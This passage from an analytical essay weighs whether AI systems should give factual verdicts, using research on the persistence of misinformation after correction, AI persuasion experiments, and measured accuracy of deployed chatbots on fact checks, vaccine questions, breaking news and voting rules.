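A single wrong answer sometimes does more harm than a right one does good. This happened in the 2023 ChatGPT experiment and, by a small margin, in Liu and colleagues' quiz. With the GPT-5.1 chatbot, right and wrong verdicts had similar effects on true headlines, but right verdicts had larger effects than wrong ones on false headlines.

In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 talked people out of wrong answers 78% of the time and out of right ones 63% of the time, although those people had been about 90% confident on average. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with wrong answers and 33% with right ones. Similarly, Liu and colleagues report that people in the quiz chose the answer Claude was pushing 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 85% and 35% for human persuaders. So AI was only a little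 better than people at promoting the truth in the quiz, but considerably better at promoting falsehoods. An AI that replaces a human adviser should therefore be wrong less often than the human was, because each of its mistakes is likely to mislead more people.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether fact checks do net good, however. When ChatGPT gave a definite verdict in the 2023 experiment, it was right 84% of the time (21 of 25 headlines), close to the GPT-5.1 chatbot's record. Yet it did no measurable good, while the newer chatbot did a lot. He and colleagues suggest that their chatbot did better because it could search the web, checked only recent headlines and answered people's questions, whereas the earlier participants just read a fixed reply. The two experiments also measured different things, so some of the contrast may not be real. But if it is, an AI that gives verdicts without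 convincing evidence does little good when it is right and can still do harm when it is wrong.

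## Studies of whether false beliefs can be undone

A developer can correct an AI's wrong answer about vaccines overnight, but some people who believed it will keep believing it. In the model of lasting errors, *r* is the share who keep believing, and a wrong verdict's harm is multiplied by 1 + *rT* over *T* further periods. The examples for that model assumed values for *r*, but psychologists have spent decades measuring something close to it.

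### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment uses a story about a warehouse fire. People read 10 to 15 short messages in order, as if following the news. An early message says that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one says they did not. Readers then answer questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?"

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the two comparison groups usually used with this design. One group reads the false cause without a correction, and the other never reads about flammable liquids. People who read the correction typically rely on the false cause less than the first group, but often more than the second. This difference from the second group is the continued influence effect. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, it appears even in people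 who remember the correction, and after a warning that misinformation tends to persist.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) discusses two explanations for why someone would use a cause they know to be false. One is that people build a mental picture of the event, and removing the cause leaves a gap in it. The other is that the false cause comes to mind automatically, while remembering the retraction takes effort.

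Their own experiment supports the first explanation. They gave 435 people a news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The report included a claim about the cause, which was later retracted. The claim and the retraction each came from either a reputable journalist or a blogger with low credibility, and each had more lasting influence when it came from the journalist. But credibility mattered only when readers learned of it before reading the statement, and not when they learned of it afterward.

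If this carries over to AI, people will hold false beliefs more firmly when they got them from an assistant they trust, but that assistant will also be better able to correct them. It also suggests that a developer would do little good by announcing that last year's model was unreliable, because people who already believe a claim need to hear that the claim itself is false.

### What makes a correction work

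The best-known remedy is to replace the false explanation with another one, such as arson in the warehouse case. Hey and colleagues note that this weakens the effect but often doesn't remove it. For vaccines and autism, the alternative would be that children happen to get the vaccine around the time the first signs of autism appear. A parent who has only heard that vaccines are not the cause still can't explain what they saw.

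Repeating the false claim while correcting it also helps. Some psychologists used to worry that repetition would make the claim more familiar and so more believable. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), an explicit reminder of the original claim significantly reduced its influence, apparently because readers could see what they had to replace. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, adds that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong.

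Retracted claims don't always keep influencing people. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which people read something bad about a person and then a retraction. One found that the retracted claim still had a small influence on what readers thought of the person, and the other two found no such influence.

### How much of the belief survives

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. After a correction, misinformation had a tiny remaining influence on average, a correlation of 0.05 or about a tenth of a standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (2017), found a much larger remaining effect. Misinformation initially moved people by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, and 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, roughly a third, remained after debunking.

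Researchers have publicly disputed whether corrections undo false beliefs about science. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis concluding that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that the meta-analysis pooled how much a correction reduced belief with how much belief was left. It counted the remaining belief as negative, so the two nearly canceled. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing.

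Simmons separated the two and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39 in place. In their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooling but put the effect of corrections at 0.39. They also say they never claimed that corrections do nothing. On either figure, about half of the false belief remains.

That half is a rough number. Only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so the two averages come largely from different studies, and Simmons warns against citing either average because the studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracin also found signs of selective publication in both directions. Studies seem to go unpublished when they find that a correction failed or that little of the false belief persisted.

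None of these figures is exactly *r*, either, because they measure average belief and *r* is a share of people. A correction that removes two-thirds of the effect may have fully convinced two-thirds of readers, or made everyone somewhat less sure.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, and worse when that source was credible, when people heard the claim several times, or when time passed before the correction. An AI that corrects itself has the advantage of being the source, but probably all three disadvantages. Its users trust it, it repeats its errors whenever they ask, and its developer may take months to notice.

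### How long correct influence lasts

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) followed 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Each person rated their belief in 16 such statements from 0 to 100 and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. Some then discussed that myth for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it using the person's own reasons. Others read a textbook-style passage of similar length on the same myth, and a control group chatted with the AI about pets, firefighters or health care.

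| Average belief in the myth | Before | Just after | After 10 days | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The table covers the people who answered every survey. The AI did better than the textbook just after the conversation and 10 days later. At two months it was still 8 points ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the advantage had disappeared or only shrunk. Both groups still believed the myth less than the control group did.

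Compared with the control group, and adjusting for initial beliefs, the AI's effect fell from 36.6 points just after the conversation to 29.1 and then 20.0, so about 55% of it remained after two months. But the table shows that most of the narrowing came from the control group, whose belief fell by 10 points after the chat, while the AI group's rose by only 5. People in the control group may have looked up the answer after the survey raised the question. Their first ratings were also their most extreme, and extreme ratings tend to be more moderate the next time. Measured against their own starting point, people who had talked to the AI about the myth kept 88% of the change.

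This result falls between those of earlier trials, in which debunking reduced belief in conspiracy theories for two months and a chatbot's effect on intentions to vaccinate against HPV had disappeared after 45 days. The conversations also had no clear effect on the other 15 myths, so an AI may have to correct myths one at a time.

### Errors people keep after the AI is gone

Nobody has run the matching experiment for wrong answers, in which an AI misleads people about a fact and researchers check two months later who still believes it. Research ethics largely rule it out. In the bunking experiments, researchers corrected people within minutes, and belief fell below its starting level. The closest substitute for the two-month experiment is research on people who work with a biased AI and then work alone.

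Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people sort images of tissue for a made-up disease. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells, and people had to judge which color was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each image. It was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells.

In the second experiment, people with the AI misjudged 35% of those images, compared with 6% among people working alone. When they no longer had the AI, people who had used it still misjudged 18% of such images, compared with 5% in the other group. So the AI had added 29 percentage points of error, and 13 of them, a little under half, remained. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% after it was removed, so almost all the added error remained.

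People also carried the mistake over to images that were half dark and half light, where the AI had never given advice and no answer was correct. In the second experiment, 58% of the AI's users said they had noticed errors in its advice, as did about 81% of participants in the third.

The experiments measured these errors only minutes later, and nobody had told participants which advice was wrong. They therefore show what happens when an AI stops making a mistake but users aren't told, as with an unannounced model update. But sorting colored squares depends on habit as much as belief. The errors may have persisted because people needed time to start looking carefully again, an explanation that Vicente and Matute also consider.

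*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows that such a bias can build up. People saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. A first group answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. An AI trained on their answers classified the faces as more sad 65% of the time. New participants then judged each set of faces before seeing the AI's judgment. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

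When other people replaced the AI in this chain, the bias did not grow. In the AI version, the AI was present throughout, so the experiment shows how people pick up a bias but not how long they keep it. Glickman and Sharot also report that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments, as we would expect if the symmetry objection were right.

A warning can prevent some of this. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In the second experiment, warned participants followed the AI into about 17% of its systematic errors, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants. After the AI was switched off, they made the same errors about 14% and 28% of the time. The warning roughly halved the errors, but switching off the AI barely reduced them in either group. In a third experiment,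 people who used the AI, warned or not, made more errors than people who worked alone.

### A month of help with fake news

People who rely on an AI's correct answers might get worse at noticing when it is wrong. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reports a month-long test with 67 people. In sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

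With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, and people who started with the right one almost never did. But when they judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, and nearly all of the drop was in spotting fakes.

This result has received more attention than the evidence justifies. The study had no group that did the same task for a month without an AI, so the drop could reflect boredom, tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session, or harder items in week four. Each person judged only four new items alone at the end of each session. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10. If using the AI had worn down people's skills, they should also have done worse at the start of later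 sessions. Accuracy at the start of sessions was 6.8 points lower in week four, but that difference could easily be chance.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a month of being talked out of wrong answers taught people little about how to avoid new ones. Similarly, correcting one psychology myth did not reduce belief in the other 15. The AI was unusually reliable because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether users would have caught a mistake by the AI, but nothing they learned seems likely to have helped.

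### What a model update can repair

Suppose an assistant has been telling people that vaccines cause autism. To undo the damage, the developer first has to find the error, which is harder when users are satisfied with the answer. It then has to change the model, or the sources the model searches, without making other answers worse. Finally, the people who believed the error have to hear the new answer and believe it.

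Most research on corrections concerns the last of these steps. In a typical experiment, the researchers show everyone the correction. But an updated model corrects only people who ask again, and a parent who thinks the question is settled has no reason to ask.

If a share *c* of misled people hear a correction and a share *k* of those accept it, then

*r* = 1 − *ck*

Suppose two-thirds of people who hear the correction accept it, in line with the more pessimistic of the two general meta-analyses. If 30% of misled users happen to ask again or hear the truth elsewhere, *r* is 80%. If the developer could get a correction to 90% of them, *r* would be 40%. A perfect correction that reached only 30% would still leave *r* at 70%, so getting the correction to people matters more than wording it well.

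An assistant that stores conversations has a record of who asked about vaccines and what it told them, so its developer could show those people a correction the next time they open it. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI company doing this for a wrong answer about a disputed fact. Companies do publish notes on what a new model does differently, but few users are likely to read them, and a parent who did wouldn't learn from them that the answer they got in March was wrong.

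A company has reasons to be reluctant to send corrections. Searching old conversations for people who asked about a medical topic is intrusive. The company would also be admitting fault, possibly to people considering a lawsuit. Many recipients would never have believed the wrong answer, and the correction would make some of them trust later, correct answers less. Even so, for a serious error that reached a million people, these drawbacks seem small compared with leaving the error uncorrected. The research on retractions suggests that the message should repeat the original claim, say plainly that it was false, and explain whatever had made it seem true. It should also come quickly.

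Reach and centralization help when bad advice has to be corrected, because a single developer at least has a list of its users. A million separate advisers who had each given the same bad advice could not find all their clients again.

### Copies that outlive the source

Some of an AI's errors spread beyond its conversations because people paste its answers into articles and posts, which other AI systems then find when they search the web. Correcting the model later does not change these copies.

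Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with AI agents in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. In the main setup, one agent promoted a made-up claim to five others that had not been told to favor it. All six could exchange messages, remember earlier rounds and search a small simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it that the others could then find.

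The ten models accepted at most 9% of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds of interaction, average acceptance ranged from 35% to 94%, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the test with two small models, removing the promoter halfway through but leaving its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds.

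Sending a correction directly to every agent worked best. With one of the small models, acceptance was 84% when nobody intervened. Adding articles that refuted the claim to the simulated web lowered it to 57%, and the direct correction lowered it to 28%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, lowered it only to 80%.

These were AI agents, not people. The claims concerned invented things, so nothing on the simulated web contradicted them until the refutations arrived, whereas a false claim about vaccines would have to compete with decades of published studies. The simulation is a better guide to obscure or new claims, which have already misled real AI assistants. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which paid services filled the web with articles promoting a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

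Copies of an error could also enter the training data of later models. Refutations might not fully protect against this, since an article that debunks a claim has to repeat it, and a model could learn the claim better than the denial. Developers therefore need to test each new model for old errors.

### How large *r* is likely to be

For people who receive a prompt, specific correction, the evidence is consistent with an *r* anywhere from almost zero, as in the bunking experiments, to about a half. A third is a reasonable guess. If the AI is updated silently, most misled users never hear a correction. Some will lose the belief anyway, since an AI's influence often fades, but *r* could well be above a half. No study has followed such people long enough to measure it.

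Whether the AI should have withheld its verdict depends on how *r* compares with *s*, the share of people who stay wrong when they were mistaken without the AI's help, so a high *r* alone does not settle it. Those people also have to hear the truth and accept it. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 results on correcting misinformation and found that corrections worked much better on claims researchers had invented (a correlation of 0.48) than on real-world misinformation (0.14). Invented claims are new to people and nobody has a stake in them, so this result gives some support to the earlier suggestion that long-held beliefs are harder to correct than ones recently picked up from a chatbot, which would make *s* larger than *r*.

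If baseline accuracy is 75%, harm and benefit have equal weight, and there are five further periods, an *r* of 80% would raise the accuracy an AI needs from 75% to 94% if everyone else learned the truth on time. With *r* still at 80% and *s* at 60%, the AI needs 79%. With *r* at 60% and *s* at 80%, it needs 71%. The most defensible estimate is that *r* is large, probably more than half when the developer tells nobody, but no larger than *s*.

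## How accurate deployed AI systems are

In the earlier example with a baseline accuracy of 75%, an AI had to be right more than 75% of the time to do more good than harm, or more than 90% if a mistake counted three times as much as a correct verdict. Whether real assistants are that accurate depends on what people ask them. A model may be right nearly every time about an old vaccine myth but wrong about a photograph that appeared this morning.

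### Fact checks by Grok and Perplexity

On the social network X, users can tag an AI in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and the AI answers publicly. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025, sent to X's own assistant, Grok, and to the AI search engine Perplexity. Fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two, and most were about politics, economics and current events.

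The two AIs agreed on 52.6% of the posts they had both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply, for example because one gave an uncertain verdict.

The researchers also compared the AIs with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so these figures don't mean that Grok was wrong about 45% of posts.

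A rough calculation can separate the AIs' mistakes from the humans'. Suppose the correct rating is always "true", "false" or "uncertain", and that everyone's mistakes are unrelated and split evenly between the two wrong ratings. Fact-checkers who agree with each other 64% of the time would then each be right about 79% of the time, so even a perfect AI would agree with one only about 79% of the time. Perplexity would be right about 69% of the time and Grok about 65%.

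The gap between AI and human checkers may be smaller than this. Versions of Grok accessed through its API, the interface for software developers, agreed with fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 revision of the study. In that revision, which used 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

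In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact check, while the opposite was true of Perplexity.

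### Whether the two AIs make the same mistakes

If Grok is right 65% of the time, Perplexity is right 69% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on about 50% of posts. If Grok made every mistake that Perplexity made, plus a few of its own, they would agree on about 95%. They actually agreed on 52.6%, which suggests that they did not share most of their mistakes.

This estimate is uncertain because the accuracy figures come from only 100 posts. The two AIs may also have answered at different times or to differently worded questions, which would make them disagree more often even if they had the same biases.

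Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge 600 posts from a sample of requests made to Grok in January and February 2026, without showing it Grok's answers. Both AIs judged 355 of the posts to be either true or false, and they contradicted each other on 64 of those, or 18%.

When the two AIs contradict each other, one of them must be wrong, so on average each was wrong on its own about 9% of the time. Their average accuracy on these posts was therefore at most about 91%. It could have been lower, because two AIs that make the same mistake appear to agree. If each was wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would contradict each other 18% of the time, which is about the rate observed. If each was wrong 20% of the time, more than half of each AI's mistakes were shared.

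Because AIs disagree with each other, everyone is less likely to be wrong at once, at least while people use different ones. This helps less if each party's supporters mostly use the same AI.

A single AI doesn't always give everyone the same verdict. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok called 233 posts true in one answer and false in another. At most about 4,500 posts received more than one definite verdict, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of those. Premise 1 of the argument from scale, that an AI gives nearly everyone the same verdict, is therefore only roughly true here.

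### What X users would get without a verdict

Grok rated 40% of the posts it answered about as true and 38% as false, gave a mixed answer on 20% and declined to judge 2%. About half of its definite verdicts therefore confirmed a post that somebody had questioned. An AI that withheld its verdicts would leave some people doubting true claims as well as believing false ones.

The main alternative to Grok on X is Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write and rate corrections to misleading posts. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample displayed a note. The typical note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, whereas Grok usually answered within about a minute. X doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate, even if other volunteers find them helpful.

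Grok may also be weakening this alternative. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes activity after Grok's launch on X. In the first three months, fewer people contributed than the previous trend predicted, and they wrote and rated fewer notes. This could be an early sign of the loss of dissent described above.

### Questions about vaccines

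Vaccine questions are easier to score because health authorities have published answers to most of them. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. About 71% of the questions were in English, 16% in Chinese and 13% in Spanish.

The models averaged 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. Much of that difference may come from the questions, which were not the same in each language. When the researchers gave two of the models 100 matching questions in all three languages, the scores differed little between languages.

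| Type of question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 93.0% |
| Effectiveness and benefits | 86.3% |
| Safety and side effects | 85.0% |
| Dosing and recommendations | 82.5% |

The models therefore did best on the kind of question most relevant to the argument from scale. Many people have written about the myth that vaccines cause autism, and nearly all reliable sources reject it. Dosing is harder because the right answer depends on the vaccine, the patient's age and any medical conditions. About half of the 150 wrong answers the researchers examined were too general. In another case, a model recommended two doses to someone aged 15 or over who needed three.

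All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants probably do better. Multiple-choice questions are easier than real ones in some ways, because one option is always right. But in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, four chatbots averaged a similar 93% on vaccine questions in Polish, with no clear difference between them.

A research center at the University of Pennsylvania ran a test that was closer to how parents use AI. It asked ChatGPT whether the measles vaccine causes autism, whether its ingredients are toxic and whether it has killed more people than measles has (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year, the most of any state.

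ChatGPT recommended the vaccine and said the best available evidence shows it does not cause autism. It also explained what each ingredient was for. When the testers asked how to defend a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history to the doctor and offered to go through the evidence behind each of the parent's concerns.

ChatGPT was less helpful when the testers asked for the main papers showing health risks from the vaccine. It promised to separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but listed none. A parent who wanted to check its verdict would have learned nothing, and a suspicious one might have concluded that ChatGPT was hiding something. The test was informal, so it can't show how often this happens.

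### The US government's chatbot

An AI can also make mistakes because of the sources its developer allows it to use. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched a chatbot on America.gov, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". The next day, CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* by Céline Gounder, an infectious disease physician. She asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong.

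Gounder notes that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime vaccine critic. Kennedy said on the day of the launch that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". But a chatbot that uses only official sources can't be better informed than those sources. If an agency published a false claim about vaccines, the chatbot would probably repeat it to everyone who asked, however good the underlying model was.

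The chatbot is also a rare public example of an AI that switched from stating verdicts to withholding them. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within about a day, it stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, but it still contradicted other claims by Trump. Some people suspected that the administration had interfered.

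The AI withheld its verdict for some reason other than uncertain evidence. The episode also shows that the owner of a widely used AI can remove a correct verdict for everyone as quickly as it can fix a wrong one.

### Breaking news

Questions about very recent events are much harder. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking AI models about claims its reporters were investigating, shortly before it published their articles. It tested Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini, and found 39 major errors in five months. It did not report how many questions it had asked, so the models' error rate is unknown.

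Many of the errors involved images and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model classified an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT also misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv.

Full Fact lists 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before its article appeared. At least two models made the same mistake on 13 of these, and in 12 of those cases the models came from different companies. The models were wrong in different ways on four others. For example, Grok described a fake picture of a political rally as real, while ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. Some overlap would occur by chance, but a convincing fake can presumably cause several models to err for the same reason, so using more than one AI may not help much here.

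OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that giving a model a link to a post is different from giving it the image. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. But by then Full Fact had published articles that Gemini could find.

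When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, several models answered correctly and cited its articles. The models still made six errors, including a new one from Grok, which said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. These results support waiting before giving a verdict on some new claims, because useful evidence may arrive within days. They also show that an AI's later accuracy can depend on people who investigate the claim without the AI's help.

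Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test of the same problem, in which 15 models predicted which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. On a scale from 0 to 1 that takes all six ratings into account, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. When the researchers gave them relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score was 0.90. The higher score mostly shows that a model can use a fact check that somebody else has done.

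AI does better with false stories that have circulated for a while. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers wrote 30 questions about false claims that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", though AI summaries in some search engines were less reliable. The claims had first appeared one to nine months before NPR published its results, so others had had time to debunk many of them.

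### Voting rules

Facts that vary by place pose a different difficulty. A voter's registration deadline is rarely in dispute, but it depends on the state and can change before the next election. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study from a consulting firm.

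In October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report. Errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, appeared in 5.9% of answers. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test says it got similar results on the web.

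The large differences between products suggest that many of these errors are avoidable. Each error may also reach fewer people than an error about vaccines would. A wrong deadline for one district in Michigan affects only people who ask about that district, even if the product is used nationwide.

But different AI products can copy the same mistake from the same website. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. Many of the errors came from websites whose information also seemed to be AI-generated, so a candidate invented by one AI could end up in another's voter guide.

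### How often models guess

An AI can avoid some mistakes by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. Its 6,000 questions cover six fields, and a language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

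The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining, so it differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%, it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 questions, so 25% of its answers are wrong. The table shows the hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis reported in October and November 2026, and how often each model's answers would be right if it knew 60% of the facts.

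| Model | Hallucination rate | Answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% |

The last column is only an illustration, since the models don't all know the same amount. But it shows that two equally knowledgeable models can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one guesses and the other declines to answer. A model that can tell when it is unsure can become much more accurate, without losing any correct verdicts, by declining only in those cases.

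A low rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, because a model that always declined to answer would have a rate of zero. In a September 2026 version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, while the most accurate model answered 67% of the questions correctly. The questions are hard by design, so these rates don't measure how often leading models guess about vaccines and autism.

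### Who chose the questions

No single figure can describe an AI's accuracy, because each group of testers chose different questions.

| Test | Who chose the questions | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues, Wack and Warren | X users | Realistic, but mostly about politics and news |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers, using health authorities and journals | Favors AI, since published answers exist |
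| Ross | Staff at a research center | Favors AI, since the myths are well known |
| Gounder | A physician | Focuses on sensitive health topics |
| Full Fact | Reporters, from claims they were checking | Counts against AI, since the claims are new and often misleading |
| McQue | A nonprofit and the firm it hired | Focuses on details that vary by place |
| Artificial Analysis | A language model | Counts against AI, since the questions are hard |

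Only the questions on X came from ordinary users, and people who challenge a post in public may ask different things from people who consult an AI in private.

### Which questions meet the threshold

AI systems plausibly meet even the stricter threshold of 90% on well-studied questions where reliable sources agree. The older models in the vaccine benchmark averaged 93% across all misconceptions, and an AI should do better still on one as familiar as the claim that vaccines cause autism. The main exception is an AI that has to rely on bad sources.

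It is less clear whether AIs are accurate enough on political claims on X. Grok and Perplexity were right at most 91% of the time on average when both gave a definite verdict. But the thresholds may be lower there too, because many people who ask are unsure. If half of them would be right without an answer, the two thresholds fall to 50% and 75%. Both AIs probably meet the first and may meet the second.

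Where people would otherwise look matters most for vaccine doses and voting deadlines. Few users know the answer beforehand, which makes the threshold low, but a pharmacist or an election office is usually right. An AI that is wrong even one time in ten is a poor substitute, so it should quote and link to the official source. There may be no reliable source yet on a new photograph or a video from a war. Unless the AI can find one, it should say what is known and withhold its verdict.

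None of these tests shows whether AI meets the threshold on questions that divide experts, such as the effect of a large minimum-wage rise, where testers may not agree on the right answer.

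## Surveys of what people believe and whom they ask

Baseline accuracy, the share of users who are right before they ask, has so far been an assumption, usually 70% or 75%. Pollsters have measured it for the claim that vaccines cause autism, but the result depends on which response options they offer and how we count hesitant answers.

### How many people believe the claim

In May 2026, the health policy organization KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 American adults about the claim that measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". Two-thirds had heard it. Only 4% called it definitely true, while 22% said it was probably true, 39% probably false and 33% definitely false. KFF found almost the same split in June 2023. Because the claim says "proven", some people who suspect a link may have answered "false" knowing that nobody has proved it.

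KFF doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer, and many people choose it when they can. In August 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,699 adults whether childhood vaccines cause autism, and 65% said this was false, 14% said it was true and 22% weren't sure (*ASAPH MMR Items*, 2025). Four months earlier, KFF had found that 75% said it was false and 25% said it was true.

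The difference is larger among parents. A 2025 survey by KFF and the Washington Post let parents say they didn't know enough to judge. Patient Care Online (2025) reports that 48% did so and 9% said that the MMR vaccine causes autism. When KFF asked parents to choose a side in May 2026, 36% said the claim was at least probably true. Many of those who answered "probably" were presumably guessing.

Even so, those answers correlate with what parents do. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a routine childhood vaccine, 57% thought the claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 30% of parents whose children were up to date. Some of the parents who skipped or delayed a vaccine may have come to believe the claim afterward, to justify their decision.

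More parents are wrong about a newer question, whether it is healthier for children to space out their vaccines. In October 2026, KFF found that about half of parents believe it is. President Trump had recently issued an executive order calling for doctors to give the MMR vaccine as three separate shots over several visits.

### Which answers count as the truth

The expected-value model counts every user as either believing a myth or not, so we have to decide how to count the "probably" answers. KFF's *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* takes the most optimistic view, that only people who answer "definitely true" really believe a myth. The table uses KFF's 2026 figures to show how much this choice matters. As before, *H* is the harm of misleading one person and *B* is the good of correcting one.

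| Who counts as holding the true belief | Baseline accuracy | Threshold if *H* = *B* | Threshold if *H* = 3*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who say "definitely false" | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| People who say "definitely" or "probably false" | 72% | 72% | 89% |
| Everyone except those who say "definitely true" | 96% | 96% | 99% |

The optimistic count therefore makes the strongest case for restraint, because it leaves almost nobody to correct.

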